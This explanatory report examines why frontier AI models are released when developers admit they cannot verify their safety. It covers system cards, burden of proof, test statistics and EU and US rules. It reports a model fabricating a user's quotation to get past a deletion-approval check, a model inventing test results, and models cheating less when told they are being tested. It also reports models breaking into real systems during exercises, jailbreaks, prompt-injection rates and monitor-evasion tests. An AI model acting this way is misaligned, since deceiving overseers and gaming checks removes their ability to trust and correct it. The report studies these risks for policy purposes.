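# Why AI models are released when their developers admit they cannot verify them

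## The gap between knowing a model is unverified and stopping it

Companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models test them for dangerous abilities before release and publish a summary of the results. In some summaries, the company admits that it cannot rule out a particular danger or cannot verify that the model is safe in some respect. It usually releases the model anyway. Several companies did so in 2025, with extra safeguards, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey by more than 100 experts. Governments seldom intervene, though a US order took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026.

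A model is unverified if nobody has shown, to an agreed standard, that it is safe. It may be dangerous or harmless, and even its developer may be unable to tell which.

### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the newest flagship model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. A program that only identifies birds in photographs is not a frontier model, however good it gets, because it is not general-purpose.

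An aligned model reliably pursues what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is watching. A coding assistant that deletes failing tests when asked to fix a program is misaligned, even if it writes excellent code. Alignment is hard to check because, as Bengio and colleagues report, models have become better at telling an evaluation from real use, so good behavior in an evaluation is weaker evidence than it used to be.

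A misuse capability is an ability that lets a person do harm with the model, such as guiding someone with no laboratory training through growing a dangerous virus. The bad intention comes from the person, and a perfectly obedient model would help carry it out. The remedies for misuse also differ from those for loss of control. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), ties misuse to the safeguards a developer builds and how it tests them. He ties loss of control to how carefully the developer trains the model, how well people can look inside it, and whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back when something looks wrong.

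A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a model, covering its tests, risks and safeguards. It might give the model's score on a virology exam, describe the filters that block questions about weapons, and disclose that hired attackers got past those filters twice.

A safety framework is a developer's own set of rules on which capabilities require which safeguards. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. Most of the rules are if-then commitments. For example, if a model can meaningfully help novices make a biological weapon, the company must tighten security, restrict access and monitor use in real time. Some frameworks go further, such as Meta's, which at the end of 2025 ruled out releasing a model in its "high" risk tier and called for a stop to development in its "critical" tier. Bengio and colleagues note that these frameworks, unlike the rules for aviation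 or nuclear power, rarely set a numerical limit on risk, and that there is no standard outside audit of whether companies follow them.

### Five steps from an admission to a halted release

Five conditions must be met before an admission can stop a release. The developer must disclose the problem. An authority must read and understand the disclosure. A rule must require some consequence to follow from it. The authority must have the power to block the release, meaning it can legally prevent, pause or reverse it without the developer's consent. The authority must then use that power.

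Disclosure fails when the developer keeps quiet, or when it publishes something too vague to act on. Developers know which safety problems came up in training and how a model did on internal tests, but much of this never leaves the company. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, an essay on the risk of losing control of AI, argues that companies' claims about that risk are too general for anyone to confirm or refute. California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on frontier models, and *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a review by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, describes transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as their core.

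A disclosure can also go unread, or reach people without the skill to judge it. If a system card comes out on the day of release, officials can read it only when the product is already on sale. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, has the skill to judge disclosures. But AISI is not a regulator, and in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warn that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee AISI access to new models before release.

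Even if an official reads the card in time, nothing has to follow from the words "we cannot rule this out" unless a law attaches a consequence to them. Most existing triggers are in developers' own frameworks, under which the same company sets the threshold, runs the test, judges whether the model has crossed the threshold and decides what to do about it. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating that judgement before release. The MPs put the lack of legal triggers first in their list of ten gaps in British law, which has no definition of acceptable harm and no risk thresholds.

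An authority that cannot block a release can ask the developer to stop, issue a warning or publish its concerns, but the developer can refuse. The MPs list this gap as well. The power to block can also come too late. Some developers release a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, for anyone to download, and no order can recall those copies.

In the last failure, an authority has the finding, the rule and the power to stop a model but does not use that power. Outsiders have trouble telling this from the earlier failures because in each case they see the model go on sale.

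### Evidence of danger and lack of evidence of safety

Getting a model to write a working attack on a power grid is evidence that it is dangerous, but failing to do so after two weeks of trying is much weaker evidence that it is safe. Bugs often escape testers, especially those with limited access or resources, so a clean result does not show that the risk is low. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, add that testers have no principled way to know whether they have drawn out everything a model can do. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), written by AI scientists, also concluded that current tests could not yet rule out a given harmful capability.

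Better testing helps less than one might hope, and *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) gives a mathematical argument for why. It describes both examiner and model by the inputs each cannot tell apart. A model that draws every distinction its examiner draws, and perhaps more, can work out which inputs the examiner cannot tell apart and reply as if it could not either, so its replies will not reveal what else it can distinguish. A model that misses a distinction the examiner sees has to give one reply where the examiner expects two, and a thorough examiner will catch it. Passing therefore shows that the model can draw at least the examiner's distinctions, but not that it can draw no others. Mahran also proves that an examiner who studies only behaviour cannot detect a model that exactly imitates a weaker one. The result concerns what a model could hide, and leaves open whether a real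 model would try to hide anything or could keep up the imitation.

Other kinds of evidence can fill part of the gap. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacked the abilities it would need to scheme, meaning work covertly against its developers. The outside reviewers objected that the company relied almost entirely on behavioural tests. When engineers argue that a dangerous failure cannot happen, they normally combine tests with formal analysis, operating experience, the reasoning behind the design and independent assessment.

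When developers admit they cannot verify a model, they are mostly saying that they lack proof it is safe. It is a mistake to quote "we cannot rule it out" as proof of danger, or to take it as reassurance because the company found nothing.

### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof determines whether a developer must show that its product is safe or the government must show that it is dangerous. US law places this burden differently for drugs and dietary supplements, as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains in *Who has the responsibility for ensuring that a dietary supplement is safe?* A drug maker must prove that its product is safe and effective for its intended use before selling it. A supplement maker also has a legal duty to sell safe products, but the FDA does not approve them first, and it must show that a supplement is unsafe before it can restrict or remove it. A supplement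 can therefore stay on the market with evidence too thin for a drug to be approved.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, wants the most advanced AI systems to require a licence, with the developer having to show that a system is fit for release. Other industries already do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that a safety case assumes the system is unsafe unless convincing arguments show otherwise.

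The venture capitalist Martin Casado has argued that governments should leave existing rules alone until they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds to what existing technology already makes possible. The AI company Cohere takes a related position in its safety framework, which concentrates on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today" (quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). Cohere's reason is that much research on AI and biological weapons looks only at access to information and does not systematically compare a model with an ordinary internet search. But Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that demanding strong evidence before acting can keep that evidence from being produced, since companies choose what to disclose and only regulation would make them disclose more.

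Regulators would also have to decide how much proof to demand. As an illustration, Buhl and colleagues describe a limit that would require a developer to show that the chance of an event killing 1,000 people or more is below 1 in 10 million per year. Nobody can yet show anything like this for a frontier model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges how hard it is to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. A drug-style rule with a strict enough standard would therefore keep every frontier model off the market, including harmless ones. One softer option is the weaker reading of the precautionary principle described in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on international law, under which uncertainty permits a state to restrict a technology but does not oblige it to.

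### An invented release

Suppose releasing a finished model now, instead of after another year of testing, is worth $2 billion to its developer. If the model has a certain hidden fault, releasing it now could cause $1 trillion of damage to other people, but the extra year would let the developer find and repair the fault. Experts agree only that the probability of this disaster is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. Multiplying the loss by its probability gives an expected loss of between $100 million and $10 billion.

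| Probability of the disaster | Expected loss | Net value of releasing now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $100 million | +$1.9 billion |
| 1 in 500 | $2 billion | 0 |
| 1 in 100 | $10 billion | −$8 billion |

The break-even point of 1 in 500 falls inside the range of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, so with the same experts, figures and model, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. If the government bears it, officials must show that the probability is above 1 in 500. They can show only that it is at least 1 in 10,000, so the model goes on sale. If the developer bears the burden, it must show that the probability is below 1 in 500. It can show only that the probability is at most 1 in 100, so the release is delayed.

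Suppose releasing a model now would bring a benefit *B* but risk a loss *L*, and the evidence puts the probability of that loss between *a* and *b*. If the government must show that the model is dangerous, it can block the release only if *a* is greater than *B/L*. If the developer must show that the model is safe, it can release the model only if *b* is less than *B/L*. When *B/L* lies between *a* and *b*, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof.

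Choosing a best estimate from the middle of the range does not resolve this, because different averages favour different decisions. The ordinary average of the two ends is about 1 in 200, which makes the expected loss $5 billion and favours delay. The geometric mean, a common choice when a range spans several powers of ten, is 1 in 1,000, which makes the expected loss $1 billion and favours release.

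New evidence can settle the case by moving one end of the range. A test that exposes part of the fault raises the lower end, perhaps to 1 in 200, and the release is then delayed under either rule. Lowering the upper end is harder because it takes evidence that the model lacks an ability, which is the kind behavioural tests are worst at providing. The burden of proof also affects who pays for the research. A developer that may sell a model until someone proves it dangerous gains little by narrowing the range, while one that must prove it safe has $2 billion at stake.

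Without any rule, the developer would weigh only its own losses. If paying $100 billion in damages would bankrupt it, its expected loss is at most $1 billion even with a 1 in 100 chance of disaster, so it would release the model at every probability in the range. Bengio and colleagues describe the general problem as a market failure, in which much of the harm falls on people outside the transaction.

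### Three explanations for inaction

Governments may fail to stop the sale of unverified models because they cannot detect the danger, lack the legal power to act on it, or lack the will. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how safeguards fail, covers the first and third explanations, noting that a dangerous capability may go undetected or that other priorities may override an accurate finding.

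Detection is the obstacle if nobody can tell a dangerous model from a harmless one well enough to justify a halt. This explanation would be stronger if independent testers with full access still produced ranges as wide as the one above, and if governments acted promptly whenever a finding was clear. A release despite a clear finding of danger would count against it. Cotra's account supports the explanation for loss of control, where no settled method of measurement exists and good scores on alignment tests may only mean that training taught the model to do well on them. The explanation also depends on who has the burden of proof, because a failure to detect danger protects a release only where the government has to prove danger.

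The strongest evidence that a lack of legal power explains the release of unverified models would be a case in which officials understood a warning and wanted to stop the release, but found no law that let them. It would also be evidence if one country used its statutes to halt a model while a neighbour without such statutes did not. If an authority had the power to stop a release and did not use it in a clear case, that would suggest another cause.

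A lack of will is harder to establish, partly because it can look like a gap in the law. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that in December 2026 the British business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected compulsory independent testing of frontier models, arguing that Britain could lose access to overseas technology if it acted alone. Britain has no such testing law partly because ministers do not want one. An unused power does not prove a lack of will either, because the authority may have weighed the risk and concluded, rightly or wrongly, that the release was worth it. Stronger evidence would be a case in which an authority let a model through even though its own assessment favoured a halt.

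## What developers say they cannot rule out

Developers make three kinds of admission in their system cards. A developer may be unable to tell whether a model's capability has crossed a danger threshold. It may know that somebody could break a safeguard it relies on. Or it may claim that the model has a property, such as alignment, that no accepted test measures. Better measurement could show whether a model has crossed a threshold, and testers can at least estimate how hard a safeguard is to break, but nobody yet knows what evidence would show whether a model is aligned.

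### Capabilities near a threshold

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than it had put on any earlier model, although it had "not yet determined" whether the model's capabilities required them. Its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The stricter safeguards apply when a model reaches a threshold, and also when Anthropic has not yet established that the model is far enough below it. Anthropic can therefore release a model before settling that question, as long as it adds the safeguards.

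Under its baseline rules, AI Safety Level 2, Anthropic trains a model to refuse dangerous weapons requests and guards its weights against opportunistic thieves. Level 3 aims to stop sophisticated attackers without state backing. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company started preparing these measures before any model needed them, because it expected one soon would. Anthropic released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 alongside Opus 4 and kept Sonnet 4 at Level 2.

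OpenAI had the same difficulty two months later with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer. OpenAI rates a model "High" for biological risk if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. In the *ChatGPT agent system card*, OpenAI admits that it has no "definitive evidence" of this ability but treats the model as High as a precaution. Fortune (2025) quotes a member of OpenAI's staff who could not "say for sure" that the model would enable a novice to cause such harm, but thought it "deeply irresponsible" to release it without strong safeguards. OpenAI had the model refuse suspicious requests and set up systems to flag others for expert review. The next month OpenAI used almost the same words about GPT-5.

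Anthropic's wording sounds more alarming than OpenAI's because Anthropic had not shown that Opus 4 was safely below a threshold, while OpenAI had not proved that ChatGPT agent was above one. Both statements could be true of the same model if the evidence neither proved nor ruled out that it had crossed the threshold. A company could also strongly suspect that a model helps novices and still truthfully report that it has no "definitive" evidence.

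More testing has not removed Anthropic's doubts about whether its models could help people make chemical or biological weapons. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, covers a single model released in two forms. Fable, for the public, has safeguards that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos, for vetted users, has looser ones. A model crosses Anthropic's first threshold for these weapons if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use a known weapon with catastrophic potential. The company finds it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model crosses this threshold, and treats its strongest models as if they do.

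The test results were mixed. On two long virology tasks, which check whether a model can plan how to obtain a pathogen from start to finish, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. On a multiple-choice virology exam with images, it scored 0.58, while experts averaged 0.22. But when asked to design DNA fragments that would get past gene-synthesis companies' screening, it met all five criteria for only one pathogen in ten. Anthropic plans to drop that test because it doubts that a good score means the designs would work in a laboratory. Expert opinions were also mixed. Biologists gave the model a median of 2 out of 4 for usefulness, which means it saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it zero.

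These tests measure performance on single steps, or experts' opinions of a plan. The threshold depends on whether a person with a science degree would succeed at the whole task, which nobody can safely test.

A model meets a higher threshold if it can replace one of the few world-leading specialists a team would need to develop a new kind of weapon. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 does not meet it, because the model has few original ideas, shows poor strategic judgement and makes mistakes that only an expert would catch. Three weeks later, the company reached the same verdict on Claude Opus 5.5 for similar reasons (*System Card*, 2026).

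Anthropic did so again in November for Mythos 5.2, although one measure had nearly doubled. Graders estimated that repeating the work of teams using Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes these figures from the system card. Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews each major card, agrees that the model is probably below the threshold but objects that Anthropic has not made clear what result would have put it above. Without that figure, outsiders cannot tell how close a model is to the threshold, even when they can see it getting closer.

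Even a numerical threshold can leave room for dispute. One sign Anthropic watches for is AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's AI progress. In September it saw no such doubling, but it warned that its indicators lag and could miss a very recent change. According to Mowshowitz, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. That range includes a doubling. Mowshowitz disputes Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold.

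In September 2026, OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra, which did meet the company's own "Critical" threshold for cyber capability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026). OpenAI gave it first to a limited set of organisations and planned to open it to paying ChatGPT users within days.

### Safeguards that somebody could break

Once a developer treats a model as dangerous, its argument for releasing the model depends on the safeguards. Anthropic believes its protections make the risk of a catastrophe from known chemical and biological weapons low, "but still not negligible". It describes jailbreaking Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards as "extremely difficult, though not impossible". It has found no jailbreak it would rate as critical, which it defines as one that is easy to find and to turn into an attack, works across many tasks, and takes an attacker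 far beyond what other tools allow.

Trajectory Labs, one of the outside firms Anthropic hired to test Fable 5.1, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to get the model to write working attacks on known software flaws. It found no universal jailbreak, and Fable 5.1 alone never produced a working attack. In four sessions, however, the testers got one by splitting the job into requests that each looked harmless and using a weaker model to supply the steps that turned the pieces into an attack. Anthropic argues that the added risk is small because it expects that weaker models could do about as well on their own.

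The exercise is good evidence that a casual user will not break the safeguards in an afternoon, but weaker evidence about a public release, where thousands of people can keep trying for months and anyone who succeeds can share the method. Filters that check one request at a time are also poorly suited to detecting an attack spread over several conversations and two companies' models.

Another test measured how often repeated prompt injections succeed. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as a web page or a file. The security firm Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 tries at each. With Anthropic's extra detectors switched on, 12.8% of the tries against Fable 5.1 succeeded, but at least one try succeeded in 36 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic considers this test harsher than real conditions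 because the attacker practised on the same scenarios it was tested on. All the successful attacks came through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which takes over when Fable's filters flag a request, though this makes no difference to an attacker.

### Alignment, for which no accepted test exists

OpenAI's 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent did not discuss misalignment. *ChatGPT Agent*, an outside review of the release, criticized the omission. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has nearly fifty pages on misalignment.

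Most of the comparisons between models come from an automated audit. An AI investigator puts each model through about 4,100 simulated sessions, based on about 2,100 mostly handwritten scenarios, and an AI judge scores the model's behaviour on several dozen scales. Anthropic cautions that the scores are often hard to interpret in absolute terms and are useful mainly for comparing models. It can report that Mythos 5.1 behaves slightly worse than Opus 5 and better than Mythos 5, but it has no score above which a model counts as aligned.

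Anthropic says the audit has thin coverage of very long tasks and of groups of agents working together. Some behaviours are so rare that "no feasible number of investigations" could characterise them well, which it calls an inherent limitation of behavioural tests. Outside evaluators, not these internal tests, caught the most serious recent problems, in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity exercises. Because of those incidents, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in August 2026. It did so even though it thought its existing arguments probably still supported the lower rating, which suggests it trusted those arguments less than before.

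Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that month, sets out those arguments. In it, Anthropic claims that undetected severe misalignment present in all situations is "very unlikely", and gives four arguments. Experience with earlier models and the company's alignment tests each make such misalignment "unlikely", while experiments with deliberately bad training and a review of how the company actually trained its models each make it only "somewhat unlikely". Together, these arguments support "very unlikely" only if they are largely independent of one another. If models behave well only when they recognise a test, that would weaken both the argument from alignment tests and the argument from earlier models, because Anthropic learned much of what it knows about earlier models by testing them. The company lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.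 For misalignment that appears only in certain situations, Anthropic makes a separate, weaker claim that the expected harm is low.

Anthropic also depends on monitors, models that read an agent's work and flag anything suspicious. To test how easily a model could evade them, its researchers tell the model to do an ordinary job on a computer and a harmful one on the side, without being caught. Mythos 5.1 succeeded 22% of the time with its step-by-step reasoning switched off and 13.9% of the time with it on. The test measures what a model can do when instructed, not what it would do unprompted. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 can control what it writes in its reasoning better than most earlier models can, which it takes as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

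Some tools don't rely on what a model writes. Anthropic uses one that translates a model's internal activity into sentences. In one coding session, an early version of Mythos 5.1 reported that its new game strategy "wins decisively" in test runs, although it had no means of running anything. The readout there described a model inventing the experiment. The researchers applied the tool mostly to sessions that monitoring had already flagged as worrying, so it can help explain known bad behaviour but is much less useful for finding unnoticed cases. They found no sign of significant misalignment in these readouts.

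### How much a clean test can rule out

Suppose a model fails in some way, such as leaking a password, with probability *p* each time someone uses it. A tester runs *n* independent trials and sees no failure. The chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is large, a clean run would be a surprising piece of luck, so the tester can reject any value of *p* that would make a clean run less than 5% likely. The largest value that survives is the solution of

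(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is about −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *np* is about 3 and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 1,000 clean trials, the tester can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. A model used a million times a day could still fail up to 3,000 times a day. A fault that appears once in 3,000 uses has a 72% chance of not appearing in 1,000 trials.

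By the same formula, rarer faults take more trials to rule out. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Fable 5.1, it found that the model worked around safety restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of responses. In one case, the model made up a quotation from the user to get past a check that required the user's approval for a deletion. Ruling out a fault that occurs once in 10,000 responses takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, and ruling out one that occurs once in 10 million takes about 30 million. If the fault could kill many people, even once in 10 million may be too often.

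The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, and real ones often are not. If Anthropic's 4,100 audit sessions were all independent, they would support a bound of about 0.07%. But most of the 2,100 scenarios appear twice, and if both sessions always turned out the same way, there would effectively be only 2,100 trials and the bound would double to 0.14%. In practice, failures cluster in certain scenarios. An earlier version of Gray Swan's attacker succeeded in about 2% of its tries against Fable 5.1 with the detectors on. If each of the 200 tries at a scenario had independently had a 2% chance of success, about 98% of the scenarios would have yielded at least one success, but only 18 of the 40 did. Some scenarios were clearly much easier to break than others, so repeating a hard one 200 times tells a tester little about the easy ones.

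The scenarios would also have to resemble real use. Anthropic deliberately fills its audit with edge cases, which makes it more likely to expose bad behaviour than an equal number of ordinary conversations. But the bound then applies to a mix of situations that no user will meet in those proportions.

### Models that recognise tests

The bound also assumes that a model behaves the same way in a trial as in use. In October 2025, Anthropic withheld the full results of one of its own tests, which put models into extreme situations where they might commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame somebody for financial crimes. Claude Haiku 4.5 had often remarked that it was being tested, so the company did not trust the results to be "representative of behavior in the real extreme situations" (quoted in Willison 2025).

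A model can recognise that it is being tested without saying so in what it writes. Anthropic used its tools for reading Mythos 5.2's internal activity to look for cases in which the model treated the situation as a test and this affected a real choice. It found this in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema (2026) reports these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and objects that Anthropic has published almost nothing on how much, or in which direction, this recognition changes the model's behaviour.

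*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an outside experiment that suggests how much a model's behaviour can change when it is told it is being tested. The experiment used a honeypot, a test environment built to tempt a model into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the experimenter added a line to the instructions stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the line barely changed the rate, from 57% to 53%. The experiment covered one environment and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings tentative. If they hold up, a tester who told Fable 5.2 that it was in a benchmark would have underestimated its cheating about fivefold.

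The earlier formula can be adjusted for this. Suppose a model never fails when it recognises a test, and otherwise fails with probability *p*. If it fails to recognise a share *s* of the trials, each trial has an *sp* chance of exposing the fault, so after *n* clean trials the failure rate in real use could still be as high as 3/(*sn*).

| Share of trials the model does not recognise | Failure rate that 1,000 clean trials leave open |
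|---|---|
| 100% | 0.3% |
| 57% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 3% |
| 1% | 30% |
| Under 0.3% | any rate at all |

The second row uses the 43% figure for Mythos 5.2 as a rough guide to the share of trials a model might recognise. At that level, recognition less than doubles the uncertainty. Recognition is a bigger problem when a model recognises nearly every test, because running more trials then hardly helps, and when testers do not know *s*. A company that knew *s* was 10% could restore the original bound by running ten times as many trials.

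A model that recognises a test may also behave worse. When Anthropic's researchers examined Mythos 5.1's internal activity, they found sessions in which the model treated the setting as fake and then took a forbidden action anyway. In those sessions the test may overstate the danger. A company that does not know whether recognising tests makes its model behave better or worse overall cannot tell whether its published failure rates are too low or too high. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a similar warning that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". It told readers to consider the results alongside its findings on test recognition and the limits of its monitoring.

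A model can also mistake reality for a test, as happened in the four incidents covered in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). The instructions described the exercise as a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet, and they broke into real outside systems. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt to hide what they had done. It has since added a score to its audit for serious harm that a model causes after concluding that its situation is not real. Mythos 5.1 does much better on this score than Mythos 5 and about as well as Opus 5, but the audit is itself largely a simulation.

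## Which dangers the rules and government tests look for

An admission in a system card can trigger a legal duty only if it concerns a danger that some law covers. The main European and American rules cover AI help with weapons, cyberattacks or both. Some also include loss of control, but their thresholds depend on what a model can do, so an admission about how it might behave triggers far fewer duties.

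### How each regime defines the danger

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", its term for large-scale harm that the most capable of these models could cause. Developers can meet those duties by following a voluntary code of practice. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess:

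- attacks or accidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation, which means distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers;
- loss of control, which means humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

California's law on frontier models, SB 53, covers only "catastrophic risk". AGORA's copy of *California SB 53* (2025) defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evade the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight,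 carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. This definition would not cover an AI propaganda campaign that swung an election, which could be a systemic risk in Europe.

SB 53 leaves out information that people can already find in much the same form from a source other than an AI model of this general kind. A developer can cite a textbook that explains the same dangerous step, but not a rival's chatbot.

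New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, originally defined catastrophe in different words. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced them with California's three routes to catastrophe and its minimum level of harm. The law firm Morrison Foerster confirms in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* that the two states' definitions match.

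The federal government looks for a narrower set of dangers. In an executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, President Trump told agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". Neither skill in biology nor a tendency to disobey makes a model covered. The White House does not plan to publish details of how it will evaluate cyber risk, Semafor reported, so outsiders may never learn the threshold.

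The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests models by agreement with their developers. NIST describes its work under the centre's new name in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The centre concentrates on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also checks for backdoors and other covert, malicious behaviour, but NIST mentions these only in connection with adversaries' systems, a description that would cover a Chinese model that secretly worked against its users but not an American one.

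Britain's AISI tests cyber abilities, among other things. In August 2026 it also reported on agents' behaviour during those tests, including actions that nobody had authorised.

### Two invented admissions

A developer might write in a system card, "We cannot exclude that this model helps a novice build a biological weapon," or "We cannot exclude that this model would act against instructions."

| Regime | Weapon admission | Disobedience admission |
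|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Justify the risk as acceptable to the AI Office, or hold the model back | The same duty, but measured mainly by capabilities |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Publish a summary of the assessment and follow the company's own framework | Publish a summary if the assessment covers catastrophic risk; often nothing further |
| US order of June 2, 2026 | None | None |
| CAISI and AISI | None, though either body may test the model | None, though either body may test the model |

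Under the EU code, a developer may release a model only after determining that its systemic risks are acceptable. It must define measurable tiers for each of the four named risks and add a safety margin, because tests may have missed some of the model's abilities and attackers might defeat its safeguards. Suppose a biological-weapons tier starts at 60% on a test of laboratory planning, and the model scores 55%. If the testers think they may have missed 10 points of ability, the margin puts the model in that tier, and the developer must apply the safeguards it has promised for it.

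The admission about weapons therefore doesn't block the release, but the developer must first explain to the AI Office why the remaining risk is acceptable and what would make that explanation fail. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act on general-purpose models, and it can take enforcement action if it disagrees with the explanation. If the developer itself concludes that the risk is not acceptable, it must restrict the model or keep it off the market.

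The admission about disobedience concerns loss of control, so the developer must assess that risk as well. The code lists "misalignment with human intent" as a possible source of systemic risk. But the developer must define its risk tiers "in terms of model capabilities", and may choose whether to add propensities, the code's word for a model's tendencies to behave in certain ways. A developer can replace unsuitable tiers with other criteria only for risks outside the four the code names, and loss of control is one of the four.

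A developer could therefore build its lowest tiers around whether the model can copy itself to another computer or evade monitoring. If the model can do neither, the developer can argue that the risk is acceptable even though nobody knows whether the model is aligned. This argument is reasonable for a weak model, since an agent that cannot escape supervision can do only limited damage. It becomes harder to make as models gain those abilities. The developer then needs evidence about alignment, but alignment has no score to which it could add a 10-point margin.

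In California, a developer that admits it cannot rule out a dangerous weapons ability is mostly meeting an existing duty. A large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments by the day it releases a new frontier model, and can do so in a system card. It must also comply with its own published framework. If that framework requires stricter safeguards whenever the company cannot rule out a dangerous ability, as Anthropic's does, releasing the model without them would break the law. A company whose framework requires the safeguards only after definite evidence could make the same admission without having to do anything more.

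A lawyer could also dispute whether the sentence describes a catastrophic risk. Being unable to rule out a danger is different from finding a "foreseeable and material" risk, and helping a novice might not count as "expert-level assistance".

The disobedience admission has an even weaker link to California's definition, because many models sometimes ignore an instruction without endangering 50 people. The company's framework must explain how it defines thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but it need not include a threshold for alignment. SB 53 does cover a related risk that the public never sees, which is catastrophic risk from developers' internal use of their models. Large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of this risk, and their frameworks must cover models that evade oversight inside the company.

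### Why misuse came first

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, point out that SB 53, the EU code and a proposed federal bill, the AI Risk Evaluation Act, all address loss of control. But misuse dominates the American government's tests and the parts of the law that require measurement.

One reason is that misuse involves a person to prosecute. Police and prosecutors know how to deal with someone who uses AI to break into a bank's computer system. The June order tells the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI, including AI agents, to break into computers. If an agent breaks in by itself while carrying out a harmless request, there may be nobody with criminal intent to charge. But having someone to prosecute also lets a government respond to misuse without restricting the model. The same order states that its section on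 frontier models creates no mandatory licence for releasing one.

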